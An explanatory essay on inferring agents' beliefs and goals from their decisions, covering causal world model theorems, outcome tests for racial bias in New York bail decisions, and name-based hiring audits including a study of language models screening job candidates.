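An observer can learn much more from an agent's choices when they know the agent's utility and can vary its environment at will. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that learns of each change to its environment and responds with the best policy. The observer looks for where the agent switches from one decision to another. At that point, both decisions must be equally good according to the agent's model, which gives an equation that the observer can solve for one of the agent's beliefs.

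The method can distinguish the two lenders that we could not tell apart from the record of repayments. One lender attributes the lower repayment rate of the minority, z0, to hidden factors, and would expect 72% of applicants to repay if everyone belonged to the majority group, z1. The other attributes the lower rate to group membership and would expect 80% to repay in the same case. Suppose both lenders value a repaid loan at 1, a default at 0 and a refusal at 0.7.

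Suppose both lenders operate in a simulation that hides each applicant's group. The experimenter announces that a random share α of applicants will certainly default, and that the rest have been moved to z1. If a lender expects a proportion q of people in z1 to repay, approving a loan is worth (1 − α) × q. Both lenders approve when α is 0. As α rises, the lender that blames hidden factors starts refusing at about 0.028, while the lender that blames group keeps approving until 0.125. Each lender's q equals 0.7 / (1 − α) at the point where it switches. Putting these values into the earlier equation for the fairness gap gives 0 for one lender and 0.2 for the other.

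The switching point reveals the lender's own q even if it is wrong, whereas the earlier experiment on group and repayment revealed a lender's beliefs only if they were accurate in that experiment. The calculation still needs the other conditions of that experiment, including a lender that is grounded in the original environment. The lender also has to believe the announcement and respond to small differences. If it ignores differences in value of up to 0.02, the two gaps could lie anywhere from −0.05 to 0.05 and from 0.14 to 0.26, so the ranges don't overlap, but they do if it ignores differences of up to 0.04.

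Richens and Everitt prove that an observer who repeats this with enough mixtures of interventions can recover a causal Bayesian network of everything that influences the agent's utility. The network records which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities. The agent has to respond optimally to every intervention of a certain simple kind, such as setting a variable to a constant or hiding something from the agent. If it responds slightly less than optimally, the errors in the recovered probabilities are roughly proportional to the shortfall, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Conversely, anyone who has an accurate network can work out how to act well after each intervention.

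Levine gives the example of a thermostat, which would fail this test. If somebody wires it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will respond to a cold room by making the room colder. A system that kept succeeding after such changes would have to track what its output does.

The theorem may not cover a variable that changes how widely outcomes vary but not their average, because such a variable may not affect the agent's choices. The theorem also requires that the decision not affect the variables that determine utility. A lender predicting whether someone would repay meets this condition, because its decision doesn't change whether they would. A doctor choosing a treatment does not, because the treatment changes the patient. Even where the theorem applies, it gives only knowledge of what interventions would do, which generally would not settle a harm gap.

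### Learning the goal with the same method

Calculating q required knowing that a refusal is worth 0.7. A lender that values a refusal at 0.63, and thinks group has no effect on repayment, also switches at 0.125, because 0.63 / 0.72 equals 0.7 / 0.8. An observer who assumed a value of 0.7 would attribute to this lender a belief it doesn't hold.

A second experiment can remove this confusion. The experimenter announces that a share β of applicants is certain to repay and the rest are certain to default. Beliefs about the groups then no longer matter, so each lender should start approving when β exceeds its value of a refusal, which is 0.7 for one lender and 0.63 for the other. The experimenter could also reveal each applicant's group and run the test separately for each group. A lender that requires a 75% chance of repayment from members of z0 and 70% from members of z1 is giving up money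 to avoid z0. If it believes the announced odds, its view of the group's reliability can't explain the difference.

This works because the experimenter supplies the probabilities, so only the values are unknown. Levine describes the classical theorem behind such methods. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between lotteries meet four consistency conditions, the agent behaves as if it were maximising the average of some utility. An observer can determine that utility up to its scale and zero point.

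Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to the direction of the goal, since a perverse lender with reversed values would switch at the same points. But the observer would get its beliefs right, because changing the sign of the values leaves equally good options equally good, so the equation for q is the same. If the lender with no goal merely follows instructions that happen to switch at 0.125, however, the observer can calculate a q for it, but the number needn't correspond to anything it believes.

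### Agents that accept any goal

If an agent will pursue whatever goal it receives, the observer can choose the goal. *General agents contain world models* uses goals chosen this way to extract the probability that an action has a certain result. Suppose a robot pushes a door that sometimes sticks. The observer tells it to either press a red button and then have the door open at most 6 times in 20 pushes, or press a blue button and then have it open more than 6 times. The button it presses shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

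Suppose the door opens 35% of the time. The chance of at most 6 openings is then 42%, so a capable robot presses blue. If the limit is 7, the chance is 60% and the robot presses red. The experimenter can infer from the switch between 6 and 7 that the robot treats the probability as about a third. Longer sequences give more precise estimates, with an error proportional to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goal.

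The procedure recovers the real dynamics if the agent performs well in the real world. If the agent only acts consistently with its own model, the procedure recovers that model instead, including any errors. However, assuming that an agent adapts its behaviour to interventions on its world model is close to assuming that it has a causal world model. *General agents contain world models* warns that using this assumption to prove that a model exists would be circular.

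*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random or cannot see everything. The result holds for a randomising agent only if it achieves more than half the best possible success rate on the goals. Otherwise the agent could choose between the two buttons by tossing a fair coin every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

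Cifuentes's result holds even if every state of the world looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. A blind robot can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough, without knowing when it succeeds. But it still needs to know how often the door opens to press the right button at the start. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, it could perform perfectly without knowing how the world works. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result, because wandering at random would no longer be the best plan.

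The false model that *World Models in Pieces* constructs for an incompetent agent can make the agent look very capable. Suppose a robot's success rate on a set of goals is less than half of what is achievable. The theorem shows that there is a different world in which the same behaviour achieves at least 90% of what is possible. An analyst who assumed the robot was competent could easily settle on that world. At least one of that world's probabilities must be wrong, but the guaranteed error may be small, about 0.02 for ten-step goals that are 90% achievable.

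The false model might be what the robot believes, or it might exist only in the analyst's reconstruction. Poor performance can come from bad planning or a bad model, and *World Models in Pieces* makes no claim about which is responsible. It gives a method for certifying particular pieces of the model, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on a single probability. At a goal length of 100, certified pieces were guaranteed accurate to within 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the earlier theorem. The certifier needs to know or estimate the true probability beforehand, for example from a simulator. In a maze experiment, agents nearly always did well on tasks that relied on certified pieces, but often went round in circles on tasks that relied on others.

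All these methods recover the probability that an action leads to a result, which is again knowledge about interventions. None reveals what the agent thinks would have happened in a particular case if it had acted differently.

### How much a few environments reveal

An investigator can rarely ask an agent unlimited questions. The first four theorems of Bellot and colleagues assume an observer who again knows the agent's utility but has records from only one or a few environments. These theorems also concern interventions, but they usually give a range instead of a single answer.

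Theorem 1 covers a new environment in which somebody fixes a variable at a known value, as the second drug does. In the earlier case where 90% of patients naturally had high blood pressure, the worst case for treatment 1 was 0.9 and the best case for treatment 0 was 0.55, so the system was certain to choose treatment 1. But a prediction about one type of patient can be much weaker. For people with a diagnosis that 5% of patients have, with the same rates of high blood pressure and recovery, the worst case for treatment 1 is 0.31 and the best case for treatment 0 is 0.84, so the observer can't be certain that the system will choose treatment 1.

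The reason is that raising blood pressure might cause the diagnosis. The 10% of patients whom nobody has observed with high blood pressure could all fall into this category and outnumber the 4.5% covered by the record. If the observer can assume that blood pressure doesn't affect the diagnosis, the original figures of 0.9 and 0.55 apply again.

Theorem 2 adds records from environments where someone has already fixed some of the variables. For example, a new regime will fix both blood pressure and salt intake, and only 20% of patients naturally have both at the new values. Among these patients, treatment 1 cures 90% and treatment 0 cures 40%. Across all patients, treatment 1 is therefore certain to cure at least 18%, while treatment 0 might cure up to 88%, so the system could choose either. In an earlier trial that fixed salt intake alone, 70% of patients had the relevant blood pressure, and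 the cure rates among them were also 90% and 40%. With this trial included, the worst case for treatment 1 rises to 63% and the best case for treatment 0 falls to 58%. A system grounded in both environments is certain to choose treatment 1, although nobody has tried fixing both variables together.

Under Theorem 3, discussed earlier, an unspecified change makes the record useless. Theorem 4 allows the observer and the agent to have some information about the new environment. In Bellot and colleagues' example, the system moves to a hospital with older patients, and 90% of them have high blood pressure instead of 40%. The smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 for those patients is −0.55.

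The five hidden types from the medical example show where this figure comes from, provided that they remain equally common. Types 2, 3 and 5, who make up 60% of patients, have never appeared with high blood pressure, so they could all have it now and all do better on treatment 0. Since 90% of patients have high blood pressure, the other 30% must come from types 1 and 4. The least favourable mix includes all of type 4, who recover on either treatment, and half of type 1, who recover only on treatment 1. The net advantage of treatment 1 is then −0.6 + 0.1, or −0.5, which divided by 0.9 gives about −0.55 among patients with high blood pressure. The same reasoning gives −0.89 for treatment 0, while Theorem 4 guarantees only −1. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not always give the narrowest limits.

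### What remains after every choice is known

Suppose an observer knew what a lender would do in every possible situation, including those that will never occur. Philosophers call these facts the lender's dispositions. They disagree about whether the observer would have anything left to learn about the lender's motives.

Interpretivists think there would not. For Daniel Dennett, having beliefs and goals means being a system whose behaviour others can reliably predict by attributing them to it. Donald Davidson argued that people can interpret a speaker only by assuming that she is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world, and that a fully informed interpreter could work out everything there is to her beliefs. On this view, someone who sees a perverse lender has interpreted the lender badly. Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions then become part of what it means to have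 a goal, rather than guesses that could be wrong. Bellot and colleagues cite both philosophers, and their definition of belief also requires only a model that fits the agent's behaviour.

Realists such as Jerry Fodor hold that beliefs and desires are states inside an agent that cause its behaviour. Two agents could therefore have identical dispositions but different motives. Ned Block supported this side with an imaginary machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It has the dispositions of an intelligent speaker, but most people would deny that it understands anything. An interpretivist can reply that no such table could exist, because there are too many possible conversations. This reply is less convincing when the agent is a lender, because an application form with ten yes-or-no questions can be filled in only 1,024 ways, and a table could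 easily contain a decision for each.

Much of the uncertainty in the earlier examples does not depend on this dispute. The two world models of the medical system predict different treatments once a second drug is in use, so both sides can agree that one of them is wrong. The same is true of the fairness gap, because it affects when a lender switches. The harm gap is more difficult, because two world models can predict the same results for every intervention and still imply different harm gaps. An agent that cares only about success rates would make the same choices with either model. An interpretivist should conclude there is no fact about which model the agent believes, while a realist can say there may be one.

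The two sides also disagree about cases with several motives. Davidson himself argued in 1963 that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason, because a different reason was the cause. Suppose a lender has two motives for refusing a loan, avoiding losses and keeping a group out, and either would be enough. If only one caused a particular refusal, the lender's dispositions might not show which.

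Software developers have a practical reason to look beyond a program's dispositions. A programmer might write a program that estimates how profitable each loan would be and then, because of a misplaced minus sign, chooses the least profitable. Its decisions would be identical to those of a program designed to lose money. An interpretivist could reasonably say that both programs have the same goal. But the developers need to know whether to correct the sign or rewrite the estimates, and they can find out only by examining the code or changing one part of it at a time.

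## Racial bias in bail decisions

American judges jail Black defendants before trial more often than white defendants. Economists who study why cannot inspect a judge's reasoning, so they have to work from the decisions and from what released defendants went on to do. A bail judge decides, usually within minutes, whether a defendant goes free until trial. The judge is supposed to release most defendants while limiting pretrial misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. Bail is convenient to study because this official goal is narrow and the courts record what released defendants do.

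### Three judges who decide alike

Economists usually trace discrimination to one of three sources. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker described in 1957, people dislike a group and will give something up to act on that dislike. In statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow described in the early 1970s, people don't dislike the group but use group membership to make accurate predictions. Membership helps them predict because the groups differ on average, or because the available information is less reliable for one of them. In discrimination from mistaken beliefs, people don't dislike the group either, but their predictions about it are wrong.

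Suppose every defendant's file contains a risk score from 0 to 100, and a white defendant's score equals his percentage chance of misconduct if released. Three judges each release white defendants with scores up to 50 and Black defendants with scores up to 40.

| Judge | Believed risk of a Black defendant with a score of 40 | True risk of that defendant | Highest risk accepted (white, Black) |
|---|---|---|---|
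| Hostile | 40% | 40% | 50%, 40% |
| Accurate | 50% | 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Mistaken | 50% | 40% | 50%, 50% |

The accurate judge works in a city where Black defendants are 10 points riskier than white defendants with the same score. The other two judges work in a city where defendants with the same score are equally risky, whatever their race. The three judges would agree on every file, and all three would change their decision about a defendant with a score of 45 if his race alone were different. We therefore could not tell them apart by changing the race on a file.

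Mixed motives could also explain the decisions. A judge who overestimates Black defendants' risk by 4 points and holds them to a standard 6 points stricter would draw the line at 40 as well. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*. An earlier version of their paper introduces the term "isodiscrimination curve" for all the combinations of preferences and beliefs that produce the same amount of discrimination. Here, the curve contains every pair of gaps that adds up to 10 points.

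Wages can be just as hard to interpret. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes a result by Deb and Renou that applies when an observer knows only the average productivity of workers. In that case, statistical discrimination could explain the difference between two groups' wage distributions if neither distribution is better than the other throughout.

### The outcome test

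Becker proposed looking at what happens after the decision. If a bank's loans to Black applicants are more profitable than its loans to white applicants, the bank may have held Black applicants to a stricter standard. Similarly, if released Black defendants offend less often than released white defendants, judges may have required Black defendants to pose less risk before releasing them.

The test works best on marginal defendants, the ones a judge only just decided to release. The hostile judge's marginal defendants have a 50% risk of misconduct if they are white and a 40% risk if they are Black. She could reduce misconduct by releasing a few more Black defendants in place of her riskiest white ones, so accurate prediction alone can't explain her decisions. The accurate judge's marginal defendants have a 50% risk whether they are white or Black. But the risks for the mistaken judge are also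 50% and 40%, so the test can't distinguish him from the hostile judge.

Court records don't show which defendants were marginal. Comparing all the defendants a judge released is easier, but it can give the wrong answer. *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) discusses this problem. Suppose the risks in a city are distributed as follows.

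| Risk of misconduct | Out of 100 white defendants | Out of 100 Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 35 |
| 30% | 20 | 35 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 70% | 20 | 20 |

An unbiased judge releases every defendant whose risk of offending is at most 50%. About 20% of the white defendants she releases offend, compared with 24% of the Black defendants, so an analyst who compares these averages will suspect her of bias against white people. A biased judge uses the same limit for white defendants but releases Black defendants only if their risk is at most 30%. Of the defendants he releases, 20% in each group offend, so the same comparison makes him look unbiased.

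Researchers have tried several ways around this problem. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2022) describes how some studies of police searches assume that drivers' responses to the police make the average driver as likely to carry contraband as the marginal one. Recent bail studies compare strict judges with lenient ones.

Suppose two judges see the same mix of white defendants. The strict judge releases those with a risk of up to 30%, and the lenient judge releases those with a risk of up to 50%. Out of every 100 defendants, the strict judge releases 70, of whom 11 offend, and the lenient judge releases 80, of whom 16 offend. The ten extra releases lead to five extra offenders, so the marginal risk is 50%. This assumes that the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released. Economists call this assumption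 monotonicity, but it is not the same as the monotonicity condition in the discussion of harm.

### New York's bail judges

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) covers 595,186 cases heard by 268 New York City judges between November 2008 and November 2013, excluding cases such as those that ended at the first hearing. The judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Among cases in the same court at the same time, the gap was 6.8 percentage points.

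Some of this gap could reflect real differences in the risk of misconduct. Arnold and colleagues therefore estimate how much release rates differ between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. They call this difference disparate impact, a legal term for discriminatory effects, whether or not they are intended. It covers all three kinds of judge in the earlier table, as well as judges who never consider race but rely on something that puts one group at a disadvantage, such as criminal records that reflect biased policing. For that reason, Arnold and colleagues do not adjust their main estimate for criminal history or type of charge. Adjusting for these would shrink the estimate by 17%.

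The method depends on quasi-random assignment, meaning that chance largely determines which judge hears a case, even without a formal lottery. New York rotates judges through day and night shifts, and most defendants come to court soon after their arrest, so police officers and lawyers can rarely choose the judge. Arnold and colleagues checked whether defendants' characteristics predicted how lenient their judge was, and found no statistically significant pattern. The result was closer to significance for Black defendants (p = 0.10) than for white defendants (p = 0.30).

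Let μ be the share of defendants of one race who would offend if released. For any judge,

release rate among those who would not offend = (share released who do not offend) / (1 − μ),

release rate among those who would offend = (share released who offend) / μ.

Both numerators are shares of all the defendants of that race whom the judge sees, and court records contain them. Assignment is close to random, so after adjusting for court and time, every judge sees defendants with the same average risk. The researchers therefore need only two more numbers, μ for white defendants and μ for Black defendants, to estimate the disparate impact of all 268 judges.

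Their main estimates of μ are 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants. Combined with the unadjusted citywide averages, these imply that judges released 86% of white defendants and 82% of Black defendants who would not have offended, and 59% of white defendants and 53% of Black defendants who would have. Weighting these two gaps by the shares of defendants who would and would not have offended gives a disparate impact of about 4.7 points. After adjusting for court and time, Arnold and colleagues get 4.2 points, or 62% of the 6.8-point gap. They attribute the other 38% to differences in risk.

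The 62% includes statistical discrimination, mistaken beliefs and indirect effects as well as prejudice, though readers can easily mistake it for the share of the gap that comes from prejudice alone.

### The risk of people who stayed in jail

Nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released. A judge who released everybody would reveal the average risk of each group, but no judge in New York does this. Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. More lenient judges generally had higher misconduct rates. The researchers then fitted curves to these points and extended the curves to a release rate of 100% to estimate each group's average risk.

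| Curve | Risk, white defendants | Risk, Black defendants | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

They base their main result on the local linear curve, which gives most weight to nearby judges, because it produces the lowest estimate of disparate impact. To check the method, they applied it to a prediction of misconduct based on each defendant's file, which they could also calculate for detained defendants. The true average fell within the extrapolation's margin of error for Black defendants and just outside it for white defendants.

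The data also give limits that don't depend on a curve. If none of the detained Black defendants would have offended if released, the average risk for Black defendants would be 23.1%, and if all of them would have, it would be 53.6%. If the estimate for white defendants is right, the disparate impact disappears only when the risk for Black defendants reaches 51.6%. That would mean more than nine in ten detained Black defendants would have offended, compared with about six in ten detained white defendants. This seems unlikely, though the records alone can't exclude it. Limits based on a release rate of 90%, where fewer outcomes are missing, put the disparate impact between 4 and 7 points. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) reanalyses the New York data without assuming a particular curve.

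Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person who commits a crime than a white person who does, the data overstate Black defendants' risk and the study understates disparate impact. Results were similar when Arnold and colleagues counted only missed court appearances, which are less affected by this problem and are the only risk that New York law allows judges to consider. Allowing judges' behaviour to change over time in more complicated ways also produced similar estimates, but these were too imprecise to rule out a disparate impact of zero.

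Arnold and colleagues estimate that 87% of the judges release white defendants more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The disparity tends to be larger among stricter judges and smaller among newly appointed ones. A judge's disparity in earlier cases also helps predict the disparity in later ones.

### How much comes from bias?

Explaining disparate impact requires a theory of how judges think, although estimating it does not. Arnold and colleagues assume that a judge receives a noisy signal of whether a defendant would offend, combines it with the average risk for the defendant's race, and releases the defendant if the estimated risk is below a cutoff. A judge is racially biased if this cutoff is lower for Black defendants. Statistical discrimination arises when average risk or the quality of the signal differs by race.

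For each race, the data provide two numbers per judge, a release rate and a misconduct rate. The model has two unknowns per judge, the cutoff and the quality of the signal, plus the average risk for that race. With 268 judges, there are 536 numbers and 537 unknowns, so many combinations of values fit the data equally well. The researchers solve this by assuming that the cutoffs and the signal quality, after transformation, follow particular bell-shaped distributions across judges.

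Under that assumption, marginal white defendants offend 65.1% of the time and marginal Black defendants 57.6%. The difference of 7.4 points (before rounding) is evidence of bias against Black defendants, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 15 points. In the model, average risk is also 5 points higher for Black defendants, and judges' signals about them are about 30% less precise.

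Arnold and colleagues then simulated removing each source of disparity. They could equalise the groups by changing the figures for either Black or white defendants.

| Simulated change | Disparate impact, changing Black figures | Disparate impact, changing white figures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 points | 4.7 points |
| No racial bias | −4.2 | −0.6 |
| Equal signal quality | 9.5 | 13.6 |
| Both | 3.9 | 6.2 |

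Removing bias reverses the disparity, making Black defendants slightly or considerably more likely to be released than comparable white defendants. But if the signals are also equally good for both groups, the difference in average risk alone produces a disparity of 3.9 or 6.2 points against Black defendants. Poor signals help Black defendants in this model because their average risk is below the cutoff. A judge who learns little about an individual relies more on that average, and so releases him.

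These effects work in opposite directions, and the size of each depends on the order in which the analyst removes them. Removing bias lowers disparate impact by 5.3 to 8.9 points, which is more than the total disparate impact. The study therefore finds both bias and statistical discrimination but does not calculate each one's share of the disparity.

### What counts as bias?

Even perfect knowledge of marginal outcomes may not reveal whether a judge is biased. Canay and colleagues show this by allowing judges to care about things other than misconduct. In their general model, a judge releases a defendant if his expected misconduct is no greater than

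detention cost + error + taste,

where the error term covers wrong predictions and flaws in how the analyst measures misconduct. All three terms can depend on the defendant's race and on his other characteristics.

Suppose a judge thinks that jailing parents does extra damage, so she releases parents with a risk of up to 60% and everyone else with a risk of up to 40%, regardless of race. Half the defendants in each racial group are parents. White defendants without children all have a risk of 20%, while the risks of white parents vary widely. Black parents all have a risk of 30%, while the risks of Black defendants without children vary widely. The only close decisions are therefore about white parents at around 60% and Black defendants without children at around 40%. An analyst who compared these close decisions would conclude that the judge is biased against Black defendants, although she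 applies the same rule to both races. Canay and colleagues prove that in this general model, the difference between marginal outcomes can be positive, negative or zero whether or not a judge is biased.

The test is provably valid if each judge uses a single cutoff for all defendants of the same race, because the difference between marginal outcomes then equals the difference between the cutoffs. It remains valid if the cutoff also varies with characteristics that the analyst can see, so better records can help. If the court recorded who had children, an analyst would compare parents only with other parents, and the apparent evidence of bias would disappear. The test still could not show that this judge is fair, because the judge's close cases include no Black parents and no white defendants without children.

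They criticise an earlier study of bail in Miami and Philadelphia by Arnold, Dobbie and Crystal Yang, who later changed their definition of bias. In *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, Hull (2021) defends defining racial bias as any departure from accurate statistical discrimination. Marginal outcomes can then show that a judge is not simply ranking defendants by an accurate prediction of misconduct. Under this definition, the judge who is lenient with parents counts as biased because she is pursuing a goal other than the one the law gives her.

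The New York study takes a similar view. A judge might be harsher on people charged with possessing crack than on those charged with possessing powder cocaine, even though the type of drug doesn't predict misconduct. Arnold and colleagues would count the effect on Black defendants as racial bias. Canay and colleagues would not, provided the judge treats Black and white defendants with the same charge alike. Both definitions are defensible, but only the second, narrower one comes close to what people usually mean by a racist motive. The 4.2-point estimate doesn't depend on which definition is used, but it assumes that misconduct is the right thing to hold constant.

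### Separating mistakes from tastes

Estimating a single cutoff for each race does not show why the cutoffs differ. Canay and colleagues note that the test cannot separate taste, error and detention cost because it measures only their sum. Arnold and colleagues accept that their evidence of bias could come from dislike or from inaccurate stereotypes. According to Equitable Growth's *The unfortunate power of stereotypes*, the researchers who studied Miami and Philadelphia attributed the disparity they found to racially biased prediction errors rather than prejudice.

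Bohren and colleagues argue that economists have often neglected this possibility. In their review of empirical research on discrimination from 1990 to 2018, most papers tried to distinguish taste from statistical discrimination, but fewer than 7% considered inaccurate beliefs. A researcher who assumes that beliefs are accurate will misclassify a mistake as a taste, and in the earlier example would conclude that the mistaken judge dislikes Black defendants.

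Measuring beliefs directly can help. If both judges honestly report how often they think Black defendants with a score of 40 offend, the hostile judge will answer 40% and the mistaken one 50%. Comparing the answers with real outcomes then separates the mistaken judge from the accurate one, who also answers 50% but is right. Bohren and colleagues use an experiment to demonstrate a method for distinguishing all three sources.

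Another approach is to give judges the correct information and see whether their decisions change. If the mistaken judge learns that the true risk is 40%, he should start releasing Black defendants with scores up to 50, while the hostile judge should still stop at 40. This works only if the judges believe the figures, since a mistaken judge who distrusts them will look hostile. Asking judges about their beliefs can also mislead, because a hostile judge may exaggerate the risk to justify her decisions. It is therefore safer to use both approaches and check whether a judge's answers fit her decisions.

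Bail judges are unlikely to be grounded in the sense Bellot and colleagues assume, because they never learn how the people they detain would have behaved if released. Similarly, a lender that refuses a whole group never learns whether its members would have repaid.

### Proving that a judge made a mistake

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test for whether decision-makers make systematic prediction errors, rather than whether they are biased. A decision that looks like a mistake may reflect the judge's preferences, or information that she had and the researcher lacks, so the test needs extra assumptions. One that would help is that some characteristic, such as age, affects a judge's predictions but not her preferences.

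Suppose half of the 20-year-olds a judge releases go on to offend. If she predicts risk accurately and releases everyone below a single cutoff, that cutoff must be at least 50%. She then detains only people whose risk she puts at 50% or more, so at least half of the 40-year-olds she detains should be people who would have offended if released. This holds whatever private information she used, because accurate predictions are right on average.

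Quasi-random assignment of cases to judges makes it possible to check whether a judge misjudges risk. The judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants aged 40, and 12 of those 60 offend. A more lenient judge with comparable cases releases 90, and 18 offend. Between 0 and 10 of the remaining 10 would offend if released, so the total for all 100 is between 18 and 28. Since 12 of these are among the defendants the first judge released, between 6 and 16 are among the 40 she detained. The detained defendants' average risk is therefore at most 40%, below the 50% that her own decisions imply, so she must be misjudging some defendants.

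The judge might instead be protecting young people from jail because she thinks it does them more harm. The calculation proves that she made a mistake only if the analyst can rule out that preference. Race makes mistakes and preferences even harder to separate. An analyst who assumes that race does not affect a judge's preferences will classify any hostility as a mistake. Assuming that the judge's beliefs are accurate leads to the opposite error, classifying mistakes as hostility. Armstrong and Mindermann's point about goals and errors applies here too, since the analyst cannot work out from the decisions which assumption is correct.

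According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City's judges systematically misjudge the risk of misconduct, given defendants' characteristics. That is a minimum under his assumptions, so judges who pass the test may still make mistakes.

### Applying the method to algorithms

Courts also use software to recommend whom to release, and researchers face much the same problem of missing outcomes when they evaluate it. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull extend their approach to these recommendations. Court records show what happened to everyone a judge released. But an algorithm may recommend releasing people whom the judges detained, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved. The researchers therefore need two quantities for each of the two racial groups. They need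 the average potential for misconduct, as before, and a measure of how closely the algorithm's recommendations follow that potential.

Software can make it easier to separate beliefs from preferences. If a program first estimates a defendant's risk and then compares it with a cutoff, an investigator with access can read both numbers. A lower cutoff for Black defendants would match the hostile judge's rule, and an inflated risk estimate for them would match the mistaken judge's belief. The investigator still wouldn't know from the cutoff why its designers chose it. If the program outputs only "release" or "detain", the investigator faces the same difficulty as with the three judges, but can at least submit the same file many times, changing only the defendant's race.

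## Hiring audits that change only the applicant's group

Employers seldom explain why they reject applicants, but a correspondence audit can measure whether they treat groups differently. Researchers send employers fictitious résumés of the same quality under names that suggest different groups, then count the replies each group receives. They don't need to know how well the applicants would have done the job.

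### Fictitious applicants

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They used Massachusetts birth records to find names that were much more common in one racial group than the other, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctive in the records but many people did not see as African American. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés. Within each pair, the researchers randomly gave one résumé a name like Lakisha Washington and the other a name like Emily Walsh.

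Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African American-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience.

Earlier audits had sent trained actors to interviews. Even when researchers matched the actors closely, they differed in ways an employer might notice. The actors also knew the purpose of the study, which could have affected their behaviour. Résumés avoid both problems, and because Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to them at random, differences in the applicants' qualifications cannot explain the gap in callbacks.

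The experiment is an intervention on the name, and it identifies

P(callback | do(white name)) − P(callback | do(Black name)),

averaged over the jobs in the study. Callbacks are only the first stage of hiring, and many people find work through friends instead of advertisements. Nor do the results necessarily apply to African Americans whose names don't suggest their race.

A name can also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to calculate the average education of mothers who chose each name, and found little relationship between that average and the name's callback rate.

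### Differences between employers

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. They applied for up to 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent up to eight applications per job. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. Within each race and sex, the study detected no difference in contact rates between first names, which suggests that employers were responding mainly to the group a name signalled.

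The audit sent enough applications to each company to also test which ones discriminate. It identified 23, using a method that keeps the expected share of false accusations to 5%, so about one of the 23 may be innocent. The 20% of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

On average, men and women were equally likely to hear back, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gender gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. A study that reported only the average would have found no discrimination by sex.

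Kline and colleagues set out to measure differential treatment "however motivated", but some of their results offer evidence about motive. Racial gaps were smaller at more profitable companies, which fits Becker's theory that prejudice costs employers money. They were larger in industries where staff deal with customers, which could mean that employers were catering to customers' prejudices. Neither pattern is conclusive. For example, gaps were also much smaller at companies with centralised recruitment, so well-run companies might be both more profitable and more consistent.

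### Running the same application twice

In these experiments, no employer considered the same résumé under two names, so the averages don't determine how many applicants lost a contact because of their name, just as a drug trial's averages don't determine how many patients the drug harms. The overall contact rates in Kline and colleagues' study show only that a Black name lost the applicant a contact in somewhere between 2.1% and 25.1% of cases. At the upper end, a Black name would also have gained the applicant a contact in 23.0% of cases.

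An auditor can run the same application through hiring software twice, changing only the applicant's group, without the first run affecting the second. If the software gives consistent answers to identical applications, the auditor sees the outcome for the same case under both groups. A drug trial can't do this, because no patient can be both treated and untreated at once. The auditor can also change one more detail to test an explanation for a difference in outcomes, or plant a known bias in the software to check that the audit would find it.

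Employers already use such software. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI-powered screening tools, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites the ruling as a reason to study how language models choose between candidates. It adapts the design of Kline and colleagues to fourteen models. The prompt told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for 6,006 real job advertisements, with the candidates in each pair differing only in name. The table gives results for five of the models, with positive gaps favouring white names.

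| Model | Released | Racial gap (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 | No |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | No |

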